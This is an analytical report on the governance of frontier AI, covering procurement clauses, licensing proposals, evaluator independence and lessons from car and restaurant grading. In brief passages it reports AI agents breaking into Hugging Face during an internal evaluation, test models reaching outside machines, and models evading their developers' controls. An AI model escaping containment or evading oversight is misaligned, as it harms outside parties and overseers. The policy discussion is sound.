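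### How far the clause reaches into a developer's laboratory

The government's right to test is the term most relevant to safety. Officials may run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors", and may suspend the model at any time, for example if they find its safeguards easy to bypass. But the model does not have to reach any particular score, and the agency does not have to test it, so an understaffed department could use a model for years without assessing it.

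The power to suspend is also broad enough to misuse. FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, who did not know what the government's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" would mean. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought officials could still use the accuracy duty to pressure a vendor, though less easily than under the earlier drafts. But he welcomed the firmer power to suspend, because AI tools can behave in unexpected ways.

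The notice requirement covers changes that materially weaken a model's safeguards or degrade its performance. It could be valuable because the buyer would learn when earlier test results may be out of date. It may also cover some safety improvements, since a stricter filter that blocks some legitimate work could count as worse performance. This is a small fault, because the contractor only has to send a letter and the buyer still learns something useful.

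A larger weakness is that many contractors resell or integrate models developed by others. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that such a contractor must report changes and incidents but depends on the developer to learn of them. Contractors must pass their duties on only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had argued for this limit in the consultation, and Will quotes its view that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship". The principle makes sense for protecting data, but it can leave out a developer whose model runs entirely on another company's servers.

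A developer might not have to tell the department if someone stole the weights of a model the department uses. A contractor must report an incident that affects a model used under the contract and may compromise government data, but the weights normally contain none, because contractors may not train on government data without permission. The developer might also owe no notice if a model under test broke into a stranger's computers.

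Developers have also lost some control over their own terms. Mondaq notes that the clause still overrides any conflicting commercial agreement. A developer's policy against writing malicious code, for example, continues to apply if nothing in the clause or the order contradicts it. If the order is for offensive security work, the developer and the agency may disagree about which document governs and would be wise to settle that before signing.

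### What other rules ask of AI suppliers

The White House Office of Management and Budget sets the policy that agencies must follow in their contracts. Its memorandum M-25-22 (April 2025), on buying AI, deals mainly with data rights, dependence on a single vendor and a preference for American products. A companion memorandum, M-25-21, governs agencies' own use of AI. Where a system's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, the agency must test the system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it and provide human oversight. An agency that can't do this must stop using the system or obtain a waiver. These requirements are a threshold, but they apply to the agency's conduct rather than the developer's.

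A third memorandum, M-26-04 (December 2025), carries out the executive order on unbiased AI. It directs agencies to include the order's principles in their contracts for language models and to obtain basic documents, such as an acceptable-use policy and a model or system card. FedScoop reports that GSA's final clause still lets the government request documentation tied to those principles, although GSA deleted the list of principles from the clause. An agency could obtain a system card that includes safety results, but the memorandum requires the card as evidence about accuracy and neutrality and sets no pass mark for the safety results.

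California, where several frontier developers are based, based its 2024 purchasing guidelines on disclosure. Bidders must declare whether their products contain generative AI, and the buying department assesses the risk before it signs a contract. The assessment covers the planned use, so it would seldom extend to the developer's laboratory.

Amsterdam's standard terms for buying algorithmic systems, which the city began to develop in 2018, require suppliers to disclose how a system works and how they built it, explain individual results and open the system to auditors. The terms became the basis for model contract clauses that the European Commission's procurement network updated in 2025. The version for high-risk systems adds duties on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity. A city that adopts the clauses gets a right to inspect, which is more than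 GSA obtained. But the clauses are optional, and the right covers only the system the city bought. A city with one modest contract is also unlikely to persuade a frontier developer to open its training facilities.

All of these buyers rely on duties that begin after the award, and most of these duties protect the buyer's own data, users and freedom to change supplier. Defence cybersecurity rules differ in that they can make certification a condition of award, but they also protect the government's own information. The department could therefore lawfully add secure storage or containment to a tender, but doing so would be unusual, and it would have to write the standard itself.

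### OpenAI's proposal to bar unevaluated systems

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes a federal threshold. Agencies would ban any frontier AI system from government-owned systems and devices unless it had undergone "a recognized safety evaluation". They would also stop buying products that rely on unevaluated frontier models, but only "in sensitive government contexts". Evaluators would examine the system as deployed, with its safeguards.

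The rule would require a system to be evaluated but not to pass, so a system would qualify even if its evaluators had easily extracted help with a chemical weapon. OpenAI writes that trusted evaluations are essential to ensuring that systems meet "appropriate security and safety standards", but it does not propose a standard or say who decides whether a system meets it. An agency could still reject such a system after reading its evaluation report, and having the report makes that more likely, but an agency that badly wanted the model could buy it anyway.

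An evaluation of the deployed system would cover its filters but might not reveal unsafe practices in the laboratory. Elsewhere in the same paper, OpenAI says it wants Congress to require security for unreleased model weights by law, but it does not make that security a condition of government purchasing. In the example, the first company could submit its model, receive a report on its filters and qualify while its test machines were still open to the internet.

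OpenAI separately proposes evaluation before public release, under which a developer could release its model if the government's evaluators missed their deadline. The purchasing ban has no such exception. Read literally, the plan would let a developer sell a model to the public but not to federal agencies while its evaluation was overdue. That may be sensible, since agencies can wait and the public market is harder to close, but OpenAI does not discuss it.

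In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology commentary on the plan, Khan (2026) regards the purchasing ban as one of the plan's more enforceable parts, because the government fully controls what it buys. The first of her two objections is that no recognised evaluation exists. Specialists have no agreed method for measuring loss of control or AI systems' ability to improve themselves, and even tests for cyber and biological capabilities lack a common standard. Without a settled method, an agency can't tell a serious evaluation from a superficial one.

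Her second objection is that a new developer might struggle to get its model tested, because it would need a willing and able evaluator and hardly any qualified outsiders exist. If government testers dealt first with the companies they already knew, the rule could in effect require buying from "a short list of incumbents". OpenAI, which would be on that list, notes in its own paper that frontier developers already work with the US government's testing centre. Khan suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, the government could run the assessments itself, which might be quicker and more independent than building a private industry of assessors paid by the developers.

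Existing law would answer part of the second objection. Federal statute restricts *qualification requirements*, which are tests that a supplier or its product must complete before winning a contract. The agency must justify the requirement in writing, estimate the cost of testing, and specify everything the supplier must satisfy, with conditions no more restrictive than the purpose needs. It must give companies a prompt opportunity to qualify, and it may not reject a bidder merely for being absent from an approved list if the bidder can show in time that it meets the standard. OpenAI's ban would probably count as a qualification requirement if agencies adopted it under their present powers. A newcomer could then insist on being tested, although it would normally have to pay for the testing.

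The same statute makes Khan's first objection more serious. An agency that has to specify everything a supplier must satisfy can't just refer to "a recognized safety evaluation". It would have to name the tests, the evaluators it accepts and how recent the results must be. It would also have to decide whether a changed filter or a new version of the model requires a fresh evaluation. Once it had done that, it could add the results that disqualify a system, starting with findings other testers can reproduce.

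## Licensing and pre-release approval: who would decide, and on what test

A well-written tender can keep a careless developer's model off one department's network, but the developer can still sell it to everyone else. Keeping a dangerous model off the market requires legal power over its release. As of December 2026, no American official has a general power to do this. The European Commission does, but would normally use it after a model was on sale.

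### What officials can stop today

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 invites developers to submit new models for a 30-day review. Participation is voluntary, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so a developer can skip the review or release its model despite a bad result. Developers' testing agreements with CAISI are also voluntary. CAISI can tell a company what it found and suggest fixes, but it can't order the company to delay a release.

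The accord that Trump and six technology executives signed in September doesn't give anyone the power to block a release either. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) describes it as voluntary and largely about having internal and external auditors assess safety. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the White House has since created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external auditors. A company could still release its model even if an auditor found its containment poor.

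The state laws work through disclosure. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and from 2028 Illinois will require an independent compliance audit every year, according to Tam. California can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, but none of the three states requires companies to get its approval before a release. California may go further. In November it proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI laboratories, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

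The EU's AI Act doesn't require approval before a general-purpose model is released, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties that the Act places on developers of these models. It can evaluate a model, require the developer to reduce a systemic risk and, where necessary, have the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because developers can release models without waiting for the Commission, it will usually be acting on a model that people already use. If the developer has published the model's weights, a recall can't retrieve copies already downloaded.

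American officials have stopped models even though no statute requires developers to apply for approval and no published test sets the standard for it. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic switch off two models, and O'Brien reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had limited new models to customers the Trump administration approved. A company that has watched this happen may treat a voluntary review as compulsory. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a new Senate bill, would require approval before release. Hashim and colleagues remark in passing that it would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. That is fair as a description of the administration's leverage but wrong about the law, because the bill would create a legal duty that does not exist now.

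### The proposals and their prospects

OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, and Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* the same month. In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays the bill's main terms and reports that an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft.

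Three proposals in Congress would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, seven weeks after releasing a discussion draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. On 19 November, Trahan outlined a revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined. The same day, two Democrats and a Republican released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, and by 4 December they had a discussion draft. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.

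Their prospects improved in November, when Democrats won both houses. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. But Trump prefers self-policing and could veto the bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting. With every member present, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, has one Republican sponsor.

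| Proposal | Developers or models it covers | What evaluators examine | Who judges | What counts as failure | If the assessor is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | The most capable models | Capabilities, safeguards and the risk of the deployed system | CAISI advises; the developer decides | No result bars release | Developer may release without penalty |
| Anthropic's June framework | Large developers, by computing power and money | Four catastrophic risks, with safeguards in place | An independent evaluator, then an agency, perhaps through a court | Any of four listed violations | No approval to wait for, but a missing evaluation is a violation |
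| Anthropic's draft bill | Frontier developers | The company and its models, for catastrophic risk | Registered evaluators, then a federal court | Foreseeable, imminent risk above stated harm levels | Developer may release unless a court forbids it |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers, with duties that depend on size | Company practices and responses to risk | Licensed independent bodies, then the Commerce Secretary | "Imminent catastrophic risk" in the July version | Developer may release unless Commerce acts |
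| SAFE AI Act draft | Frontier developers | Models before internal or external use | Government evaluators inside the company, then the Commerce Secretary | Missing a government standard, or unacceptable danger | Use waits where a test must come first |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Models before release | Independent verification bodies and the new regulator | The regulator withholds approval | Release waits, unless late approval is automatic |

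### Where the proposals differ

Anthropic's proposal would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The computing threshold is a tenth of California's, so it would reach smaller models. But the proposal would not cover a company that spent $300 million on one very dangerous model and had no sales. Anthropic suggests adding a threshold based on capabilities later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

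The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, has a wider gap. Introduced by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a dangerous system. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers a system offered to others only if its training cost more than $100 million in computing and its operator earned at least $500 million from it the year before. Read literally, the bill would exclude a new system until the year after its operator earned that much from it.

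Under Representative Pramila Jayapal's outline, an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter approved by Congress and renewed every ten years, and its high-risk systems would need federal approval before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the outline doesn't define an AI company. A charter review could cover a developer's security and management, which a test of one model would miss. But Congress would be a poor judge of both, and renewal every ten years is far too infrequent for this industry.

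Anthropic's June framework gives the most exact account of failure. The agency could act in four cases:

- The developer has not completed and published the required system cards, risk reports or independent evaluations.
- The evaluator was not sufficiently disinterested or qualified.
- The evaluator lacked the time or access to do the job properly.
- The company's own risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite their safeguards.

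The first three concern the process, and an assessor can mostly check them as facts. The fourth concerns danger, but the agency need not measure the danger, because someone else must already have found it. The remedies are weaker than the list suggests. Besides imposing fines, the agency could bar the developer from deploying further covered models until it corrected the violation. The agency could also restrict a model already in use, but only in extreme cases. A developer that skipped an evaluation might therefore go on selling the unevaluated model while the agency held up the next one.

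Anthropic's later draft would make it much harder for the government to block a model. The government could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The draft would also stop the Commerce Department from ever setting standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Because the draft would override many state laws, only Congress could make the rules stricter afterwards.

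OpenAI also wants its proposed federal framework to override state laws on frontier safety. The three bills in Congress would leave stronger state laws in force. This is a reversal for FRONTIER, whose July version barred states from adding "new substantive obligations" in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Keeping state laws would require developers to satisfy several authorities, but a weak federal test would do less harm if California could impose a stricter one.

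The effect of a delay depends on who each proposal lets decide. OpenAI would have Congress set a deadline for CAISI's evaluation and let the developer release its model if CAISI missed it for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware. The evaluation requirement would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, so the government could postpone evaluations indefinitely by underfunding CAISI. Under a power to block, as in FRONTIER, the developer could also release its model if the government did not act. MONITOR requires approval, so the developer would have to wait, but adding one clause that treated applications as approved after a deadline would bring it much closer to OpenAI's plan.

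None of these proposals grades developers, so a developer that far exceeded the minimum would get no faster review or lighter inspection for it. FRONTIER adjusts a company's duties to its revenue and resources, but not to its performance. Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators, not developers, on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and then assign highly rated ones to developers at random.

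### One disputed result under three regimes

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model would help a novice with biological weapons. It recruits 40 people without scientific training to attempt a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills. Nine of the 20 who use the model succeed, compared with five of the 20 who use only the internet. If the model were no help, its users would still lead by at least this much about 16 per cent of the time by chance.

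The developer concludes that the trial found no significant effect. Its outside evaluator answers that the success rate rose from 25 to 45 per cent and that the trial was too small to dismiss such an increase. Both are reading the figures correctly, because the results are compatible both with no improvement and with a gain of nearly 50 percentage points.

If CAISI examines the model with its safeguards in place, sides with the evaluator and recommends stricter filters, the developer can still release the model under OpenAI's blueprint after publishing the finding and explaining why it disagrees. A cautious buyer could read the published dispute and decide not to buy. If CAISI instead wants to repeat the trial with 200 people and can't finish by the deadline, the developer may release the model without penalty.

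Under Anthropic's draft bill, an evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. An inconclusive trial is hardly evidence of an imminent risk. If the department acted anyway, it would have to persuade a federal court that the model was likely enough to cause harm on the stated scale. The court would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluator, and would also have to consider how a blocking order would hurt the developer, users and the public. The department would probably lose if its evidence were an inconclusive trial.

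The same company's June framework could produce a different answer. If the evaluator had concluded that the model posed a significant catastrophic risk even with its safeguards, that finding would be a violation. The agency would have to show that the evaluator had made the finding, but would not have to prove the danger independently. If the evaluator had called the evidence inconclusive, the agency might have no violation to act on.

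Under the MONITOR Act, the developer would need approval, so the dispute would delay the release until the regulator was satisfied. The developer would then have good reason to pay for a larger trial. If that trial had 100 people in each group and the same success rates as in the smaller one, chance would produce such a lead less than 1 per cent of the time, and the regulator would have solid grounds to refuse approval or demand better safeguards. If the two groups' success rates were nearly equal, the regulator would have little reason to block the release.

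So the disputed trial probably leads to release under the first two regimes and to a delay under MONITOR. The difference comes mainly from who must act while the evidence is unclear. Under MONITOR, users wait several months for a model that may be harmless, while the other two regimes release the model to the public before anyone has run the trial that would have shown the danger if it is dangerous.

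### Whether an agency could do the work

CAISI's small budget would not cover many of those trials. OpenAI wants Congress to fund CAISI properly, let it hire quickly at competitive pay and give it secure computing before assigning it major new duties. Khan objects to OpenAI's purchasing ban because specialists have no agreed method for measuring some of the main risks. That objection applies at least as strongly to a licence that depends on the results. Anthropic concedes that a mature group of independent evaluators does not yet exist.

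However, waiting until evaluation capacity exists could mean waiting indefinitely, because few people will build an evaluation business without customers. Anthropic would require developers to engage an evaluator within six months of a law's enactment, and suggests public or pooled funding for evaluators. Jayapal would pay for federal testing through charter fees, which would tie the regulator's income to the industry's size but also make the regulator depend on the companies it oversees.

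The SAFE AI Act draft allows more time. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months, or about July 2028 if Congress passed the bill in January 2027. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem. Some people expect AI systems to be able to train more powerful successors on their own as early as the summer of 2027. If they are right, the main rules would take effect a year late.

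A new regulator could start with easier checks, such as whether a developer had published its system card and given its evaluator adequate access. It could make these checks within weeks, while it hired people who could assess biological risk. Thin staffing is a good reason to phase in the tests, but a weaker reason to adopt OpenAI's rule that a model can be released if its test is late, since that rule offers least protection when the agency is most overstretched.

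### Who pays the evaluators

Several proposals rely on outside evaluators, and the companies they evaluate may pay them. Anthropic's draft would permit this as long as payment didn't depend on the result. Companies then couldn't pay only for a favorable result, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. The draft would also let evaluators certify themselves. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicting that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

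FRONTIER deals with this by having the Commerce Department license evaluators. Under the July version, described in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), a new under secretary for AI security would do the licensing. Licensing would exclude unqualified evaluators, but a developer could still choose the most lenient of those who qualify. Anthropic's June framework has a better remedy, which is to assign evaluators at random and pay them from an industry fund so that none depends on one developer for its fees. It also suggests a waiting period before evaluators can take certain jobs. The October draft drops the standards that such a remedy would need.

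The SAFE AI Act would avoid private fees by putting government employees inside the companies. But officials who work beside a developer's staff every day may come to share their outlook, and some will hope for a job there. Developers could capture evaluators under either arrangement, though publication helps with both. Anthropic's framework would have evaluators publish where they disagreed with the company's risk report, which would let outsiders see a pattern of leniency.

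### Political discretion

After the Pentagon's label and the June export order, Anthropic had good reason to fear a regulator with broad powers. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks the company has drawn the wrong lesson and now worries more about enforcement against itself than about whether the government can enforce rules against everyone.

Court review can protect a developer from an official with a grudge, but the October draft favors the developer. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the court must consider the harm from blocking a model but need not consider the harm from leaving it on sale. He also thinks the draft would make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than under existing law. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called the draft's language on state laws "not precise enough",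 promised to revise it, and suggested that future proposals would address some of the other problems.

Anthropic had already described a fairer arrangement in June. The agency could act only on the listed violations, would have to treat equally capable models alike, and would face a quick appeal. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, it could impose a temporary order that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. A political appointee could still misuse such an order, but only for that period.

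Industry self-regulation doesn't remove political discretion, as the June export order showed. It also puts careful developers at a disadvantage to less careful rivals. Schiff told a technology summit in October that the industry faces too much profit motive and "too much of a collective action problem" for voluntary safeguards to work, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. A published test that applies to every developer would at least give companies the same standard to argue over in court, whether or not the government favours them.

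### Models that nobody has released

The strongest objection to a release licence is that it comes too late for some dangers. The first company in the example let test models reach outside computers before it had anything to sell. A rule about public releases would not have prevented a similar incident in July 2026, when agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation that involved an unreleased model.

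Lieu and Moran introduced their Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that breach, but the bill would probably not have covered it. It applies to systems offered to others and to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The exclusion is understandable, since testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose and a shutdown order every time they succeeded would discourage testing. But the bill could treat an attack on someone else's servers differently from a failure that stays in the laboratory.

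OpenAI's blueprint would not extend its mandatory pre-release evaluation to internal use, but it does provide for periodic outside assessments of highly capable internal deployments and of how the company monitors them. Anthropic's June framework would require risk reports to cover internal models that are substantially riskier than those on sale. Either the assessments or the reports could reveal a dangerous practice, though perhaps months after it began, because Anthropic's reports would be due only every six months.

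The SAFE AI Act draft would have government evaluators test models before companies use them internally. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues interpret as a power to ban fully automated AI research. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive similarly proposed mandatory risk assessments before companies train or internally deploy advanced models, and suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before they use a powerful new model to help build its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports both ideas and Representative Greg Casar's view that only a ban on uncontrollable AI would be enough.

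Developers can fairly object that they make many versions of a model and that requiring a permit for each would stop research. They can also object that inspectors would see their most valuable secrets. Neither problem requires exempting internal use. OpenAI proposes thresholds for when a changed model needs a new evaluation before release, and a regulator could apply similar ones inside the company, so that only large jumps in capability were held for approval. Anthropic's proposal would bar evaluators from copying or disclosing confidential details and require strong security from anyone with privileged access.

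Containment is also easier to inspect before an experiment than most other safety practices. Before the models ran, an evaluator inside the first company could have checked whether the test machines had an open route to the internet. If a licence had applied only to releases, the evaluator would not have checked until after the models had used that route.

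## Evidence from licensing, certification and public ratings in other industries

No authority has licensed frontier AI for long enough to show how developers would respond. Other industries have had legal minimums, grades or both for decades, and researchers have measured how some firms responded. The results depend mainly on whether customers can see a grade, how much a firm gains by reaching a threshold, whether the firm can predict the test, and whether the assessor depends on the firm.

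### Crash-test stars above a legal minimum

A carmaker cannot sell a new model in the EU without *type approval*, which requires the model to pass a set of legal tests. Euro NCAP, a separate testing programme, crashes cars and publishes star ratings that have no legal force. In 2017 it gave the Fiat Punto no stars, but Fiat could still sell the car. The same model had earned five stars in 2005, before Euro NCAP made its tests harder.

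Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, checked the stars against Swedish police reports of car-to-car crashes between January 1994 and March 2000. Police reports do not record speeds, so the study used the other driver in each crash as the comparison. If x₁ is the number of crashes that injured both drivers, x₂ the number that injured only the driver of the rated car and x₃ the number that injured only the other driver, the relative risk is

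R = (x₁ + x₂)/(x₁ + x₃)

For severe and fatal injuries in three-star cars, the counts were 68, 59 and 140, so R = (68 + 59)/(68 + 140), or 0.61. Heavier cars protect their own drivers but increase the risk to the other driver, so the study also adjusted for weight, by 7 per cent of risk for every 100 kg.

| Rating | Crashes with a severe or fatal injury | Relative risk of severe or fatal injury | The same, without the effect of weight | Relative risk of any injury, without the effect of weight |
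|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not rated | 1,227 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| Two stars | 226 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 1.06 |
| Three stars | 267 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 1.12 |
| Four stars | 59 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 1.04 |

Lie and Tingvall conclude that cars with three or four stars were about 30 per cent safer in severe crashes than two-star or unrated cars. The stars made no difference to minor injuries, and the 59 four-star cases are too few to show whether four-star cars were safer than three-star cars. They also caution that the result does not prove that stars predict safety, especially for a single model. Companies that care about safety may make cars that do well both in the tests and on the road, but a car designed only for the tests might not do well on the road.

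Car buyers pay partly for their own protection, but pedestrians have no say in the purchase, like the strangers whom an AI containment failure would harm. In *The Correlation Between Pedestrian Injury Severity in Real-Life Crashes and Euro NCAP*, Strandroth, Rizzi and colleagues found that, on roads with speed limits up to 50 km/h, pedestrians hit by cars with two stars for pedestrian protection had a 17 per cent lower average risk of lasting impairment than those hit by one-star cars, and a 38 per cent lower risk of the more serious kinds. From 2009 Euro NCAP combined pedestrian protection with its other scores in one overall rating, but set a minimum in each area for every star level, so a carmaker could no longer earn top marks by protecting only the people inside.

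Less is known about how much the star ratings changed what carmakers did. *Comparison of Euro NCAP test results with Folksam car model safety ratings* reports substantial improvements in protection over the first 80 or so models tested. But the EU also made new frontal and side-impact tests compulsory for new types of car in 1998, and there was no unrated group of carmakers for comparison. Euro NCAP probably sped up the improvement, but these figures can't show by how much.

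Carmakers could advertise their crash-test star ratings, and AI developers could do the same with a published safety grade. It would be much harder to check whether the AI grade predicted safety. If highly rated developers had 30 per cent fewer severe incidents than an equally active group of poorly rated ones, researchers would need about 250 severe incidents across both groups for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Researchers in Sweden had that many severe crashes to study, but waiting for 250 severe AI incidents would be unacceptable.

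### Restaurant grades and the cleaner kitchens behind them

Los Angeles County already inspected its restaurants when a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens in November 1997. From January 1998, inspectors also gave each restaurant a card for its window showing an A for 90 to 100 points, a B for 80 to 89, a C for 70 to 79, or the numerical score if it was below 70. The county also kept a minimum standard, closing restaurants that scored below 60 twice in a row or had a severe problem such as an infestation. Restaurants had to display the card only in cities that adopted the county's rule.

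*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) reported that compulsory hygiene grade cards raised restaurants' inspection scores by 4.40 points on average, or 5.3 per cent, after allowing for changes in the scoring rules. The sample covered 13,544 restaurants. Before the cards were introduced, a restaurant's takings did not vary with its hygiene score. Once cards were compulsory, takings rose by 5.7 per cent at restaurants with an A and 0.7 per cent at those with a B, and fell by about 1 per cent at those with a C. Optional cards raised scores by 3.25 points, possibly because owners expected the cards to become compulsory.

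Scores could also have risen because inspectors became more lenient, so Jin and Leslie looked at hospital records and estimated that the cards cut admissions for food-borne illness by 20 per cent. Nearly 30 jurisdictions have since adopted restaurant grades. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that officials or commentators cited the health result in 61 per cent of the debates they identified.

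Ho and colleagues reproduced the estimate but showed that the end of a salmonella outbreak probably explains it. In the mid-1990s, contaminated eggs caused one of California's worst salmonella outbreaks, centred on the south of the state. As the outbreak faded, illness fell across Southern California, including in counties that had not changed their restaurant grading. In 1998 reported salmonella cases fell by 20 per cent in Los Angeles and by 41 per cent in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants. When the researchers applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, as if it had introduced cards too, they found the same "effect". The effect disappeared when they compared Los Angeles with its neighbours and corrected the original statistical model.

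In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions fell in Los Angeles compared with the rest of California, but agreed that the fall was not significant compared with Southern California. They suggested that the cards might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found no significant ones, so the outbreak is the better explanation. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, which still stand. Customers evidently responded to the cards, but there is no longer good evidence that fewer people fell seriously ill.

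The difficulty Ho and colleagues had in measuring illness would be worse with AI. They note in an earlier version of their study that a few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions, so a sound analysis could easily miss a large real improvement. Data on milder cases helped to settle the question. Los Angeles had about 213 hospital admissions a year for salmonella but 1,701 laboratory-confirmed cases, which made the outbreak much easier to see. An authority that grades AI developers would similarly need reports of minor incidents, such as a test model that reached a machine it was forbidden to access and did nothing there. It would also have to allow for common causes, because if every developer fixed the same flaw in a shared testing tool, incidents would fall at all of them and any new grading scheme would appear to have worked.

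### How inspectors behave near a grade boundary

*Fudging the Nudge* (Ho 2012) examined cities where restaurant grading was already in force. In San Diego's latest scores as of November 2011, 703 restaurants had exactly 90 points, the minimum for an A, and two had 89. Of 8,941 graded restaurants, eight had a B and none had a C. Owners could pay for a new inspection, and half of the restaurants that had scored below 90 were back above it within a week, but these cases were too few to explain the gap between 89 and 90. One inspector had told a newspaper years earlier that he usually warned restaurants when they were about to score 89.

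A San Diego official told NBC San Diego that, unlike a school grade, an A means only that a restaurant met the standards. The county's letter grade is therefore a pass-fail threshold that nearly every restaurant passes. The underlying scores contained more information, because a restaurant that scored 95 or more at one inspection had an 80 per cent chance of doing so at the next, compared with 47 per cent for a restaurant that had scored lower.

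New York introduced letter grades for restaurants in 2010, with an A requiring 13 points or fewer. Before grading, inspectors recorded 1,424 scores of 13 and 1,784 scores of 14. Afterwards, they recorded 3,923 scores of 13 and 1,416 scores of 14. Ho found no discernible fall in food-borne illness, and found that grading had diverted inspectors from more dangerous restaurants to disputes over grades.

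To make an A grade harder to keep, Los Angeles County began deducting three extra points from restaurants with two or more major violations (Los Angeles County Department of Public Health, *Changes to the Retail Food Facility Grading System*, 2016). Two four-point violations used to leave a restaurant with 92 points and an A, but now leave it with 89 and a B. If the inspector records one of them as a minor, two-point violation, the restaurant gets 94 and keeps its A. Makofske (2025), in *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?*, estimates that inspectors became 46 per cent more likely to choose the smaller deduction where the new rule put a letter grade at stake. The inspectors who responded most to the grade seemed to be the stricter ones in general. The others often chose the smaller deduction regardless of the effect on the grade.

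So the large difference in consequences between grades makes owners clean their kitchens, but it also makes inspectors reluctant to give a restaurant the lower grade. *Mandatory disclosure, letter-grade systems, and corruption* (Makofske, 2020) points out that publishing the numerical score would give much less reason to manipulate it near a grade boundary. The pressure on assessors would be stronger in AI. An inspector who gives a restaurant a B disappoints one owner among thousands, but an evaluator with six developers as clients could lose a sixth of its business by failing one. However, outsiders could review six AI assessments a year in full, which would be impossible for every restaurant inspection in Los Angeles.

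### Products designed to reach a line

Energy Star is a voluntary American label for energy-efficient products. It shows only that an appliance meets the efficiency requirement, not by how much it exceeds it. *Bunching with the Stars* (Houde, 2018) found that manufacturers designed many products to exactly meet the requirement and charged more for them. For refrigerators, the extra price matched what the average buyer was willing to pay for the label, so manufacturers probably kept much of the benefit.

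A simple example shows why firms cluster at a pass-fail threshold. Suppose a safety certificate requires a score of 60 and adds £5 million to a developer's profit, and each point costs £500,000 to achieve. A developer that would otherwise score 52 spends £4 million to reach 60 and gains £1 million overall. A developer at 45 would have to spend £7.5 million, so it does nothing. A developer at 75 earns the same £5 million as one at 60. Unless its customers pay for the extra 15 points, it can save £7.5 million by cutting back to the threshold.

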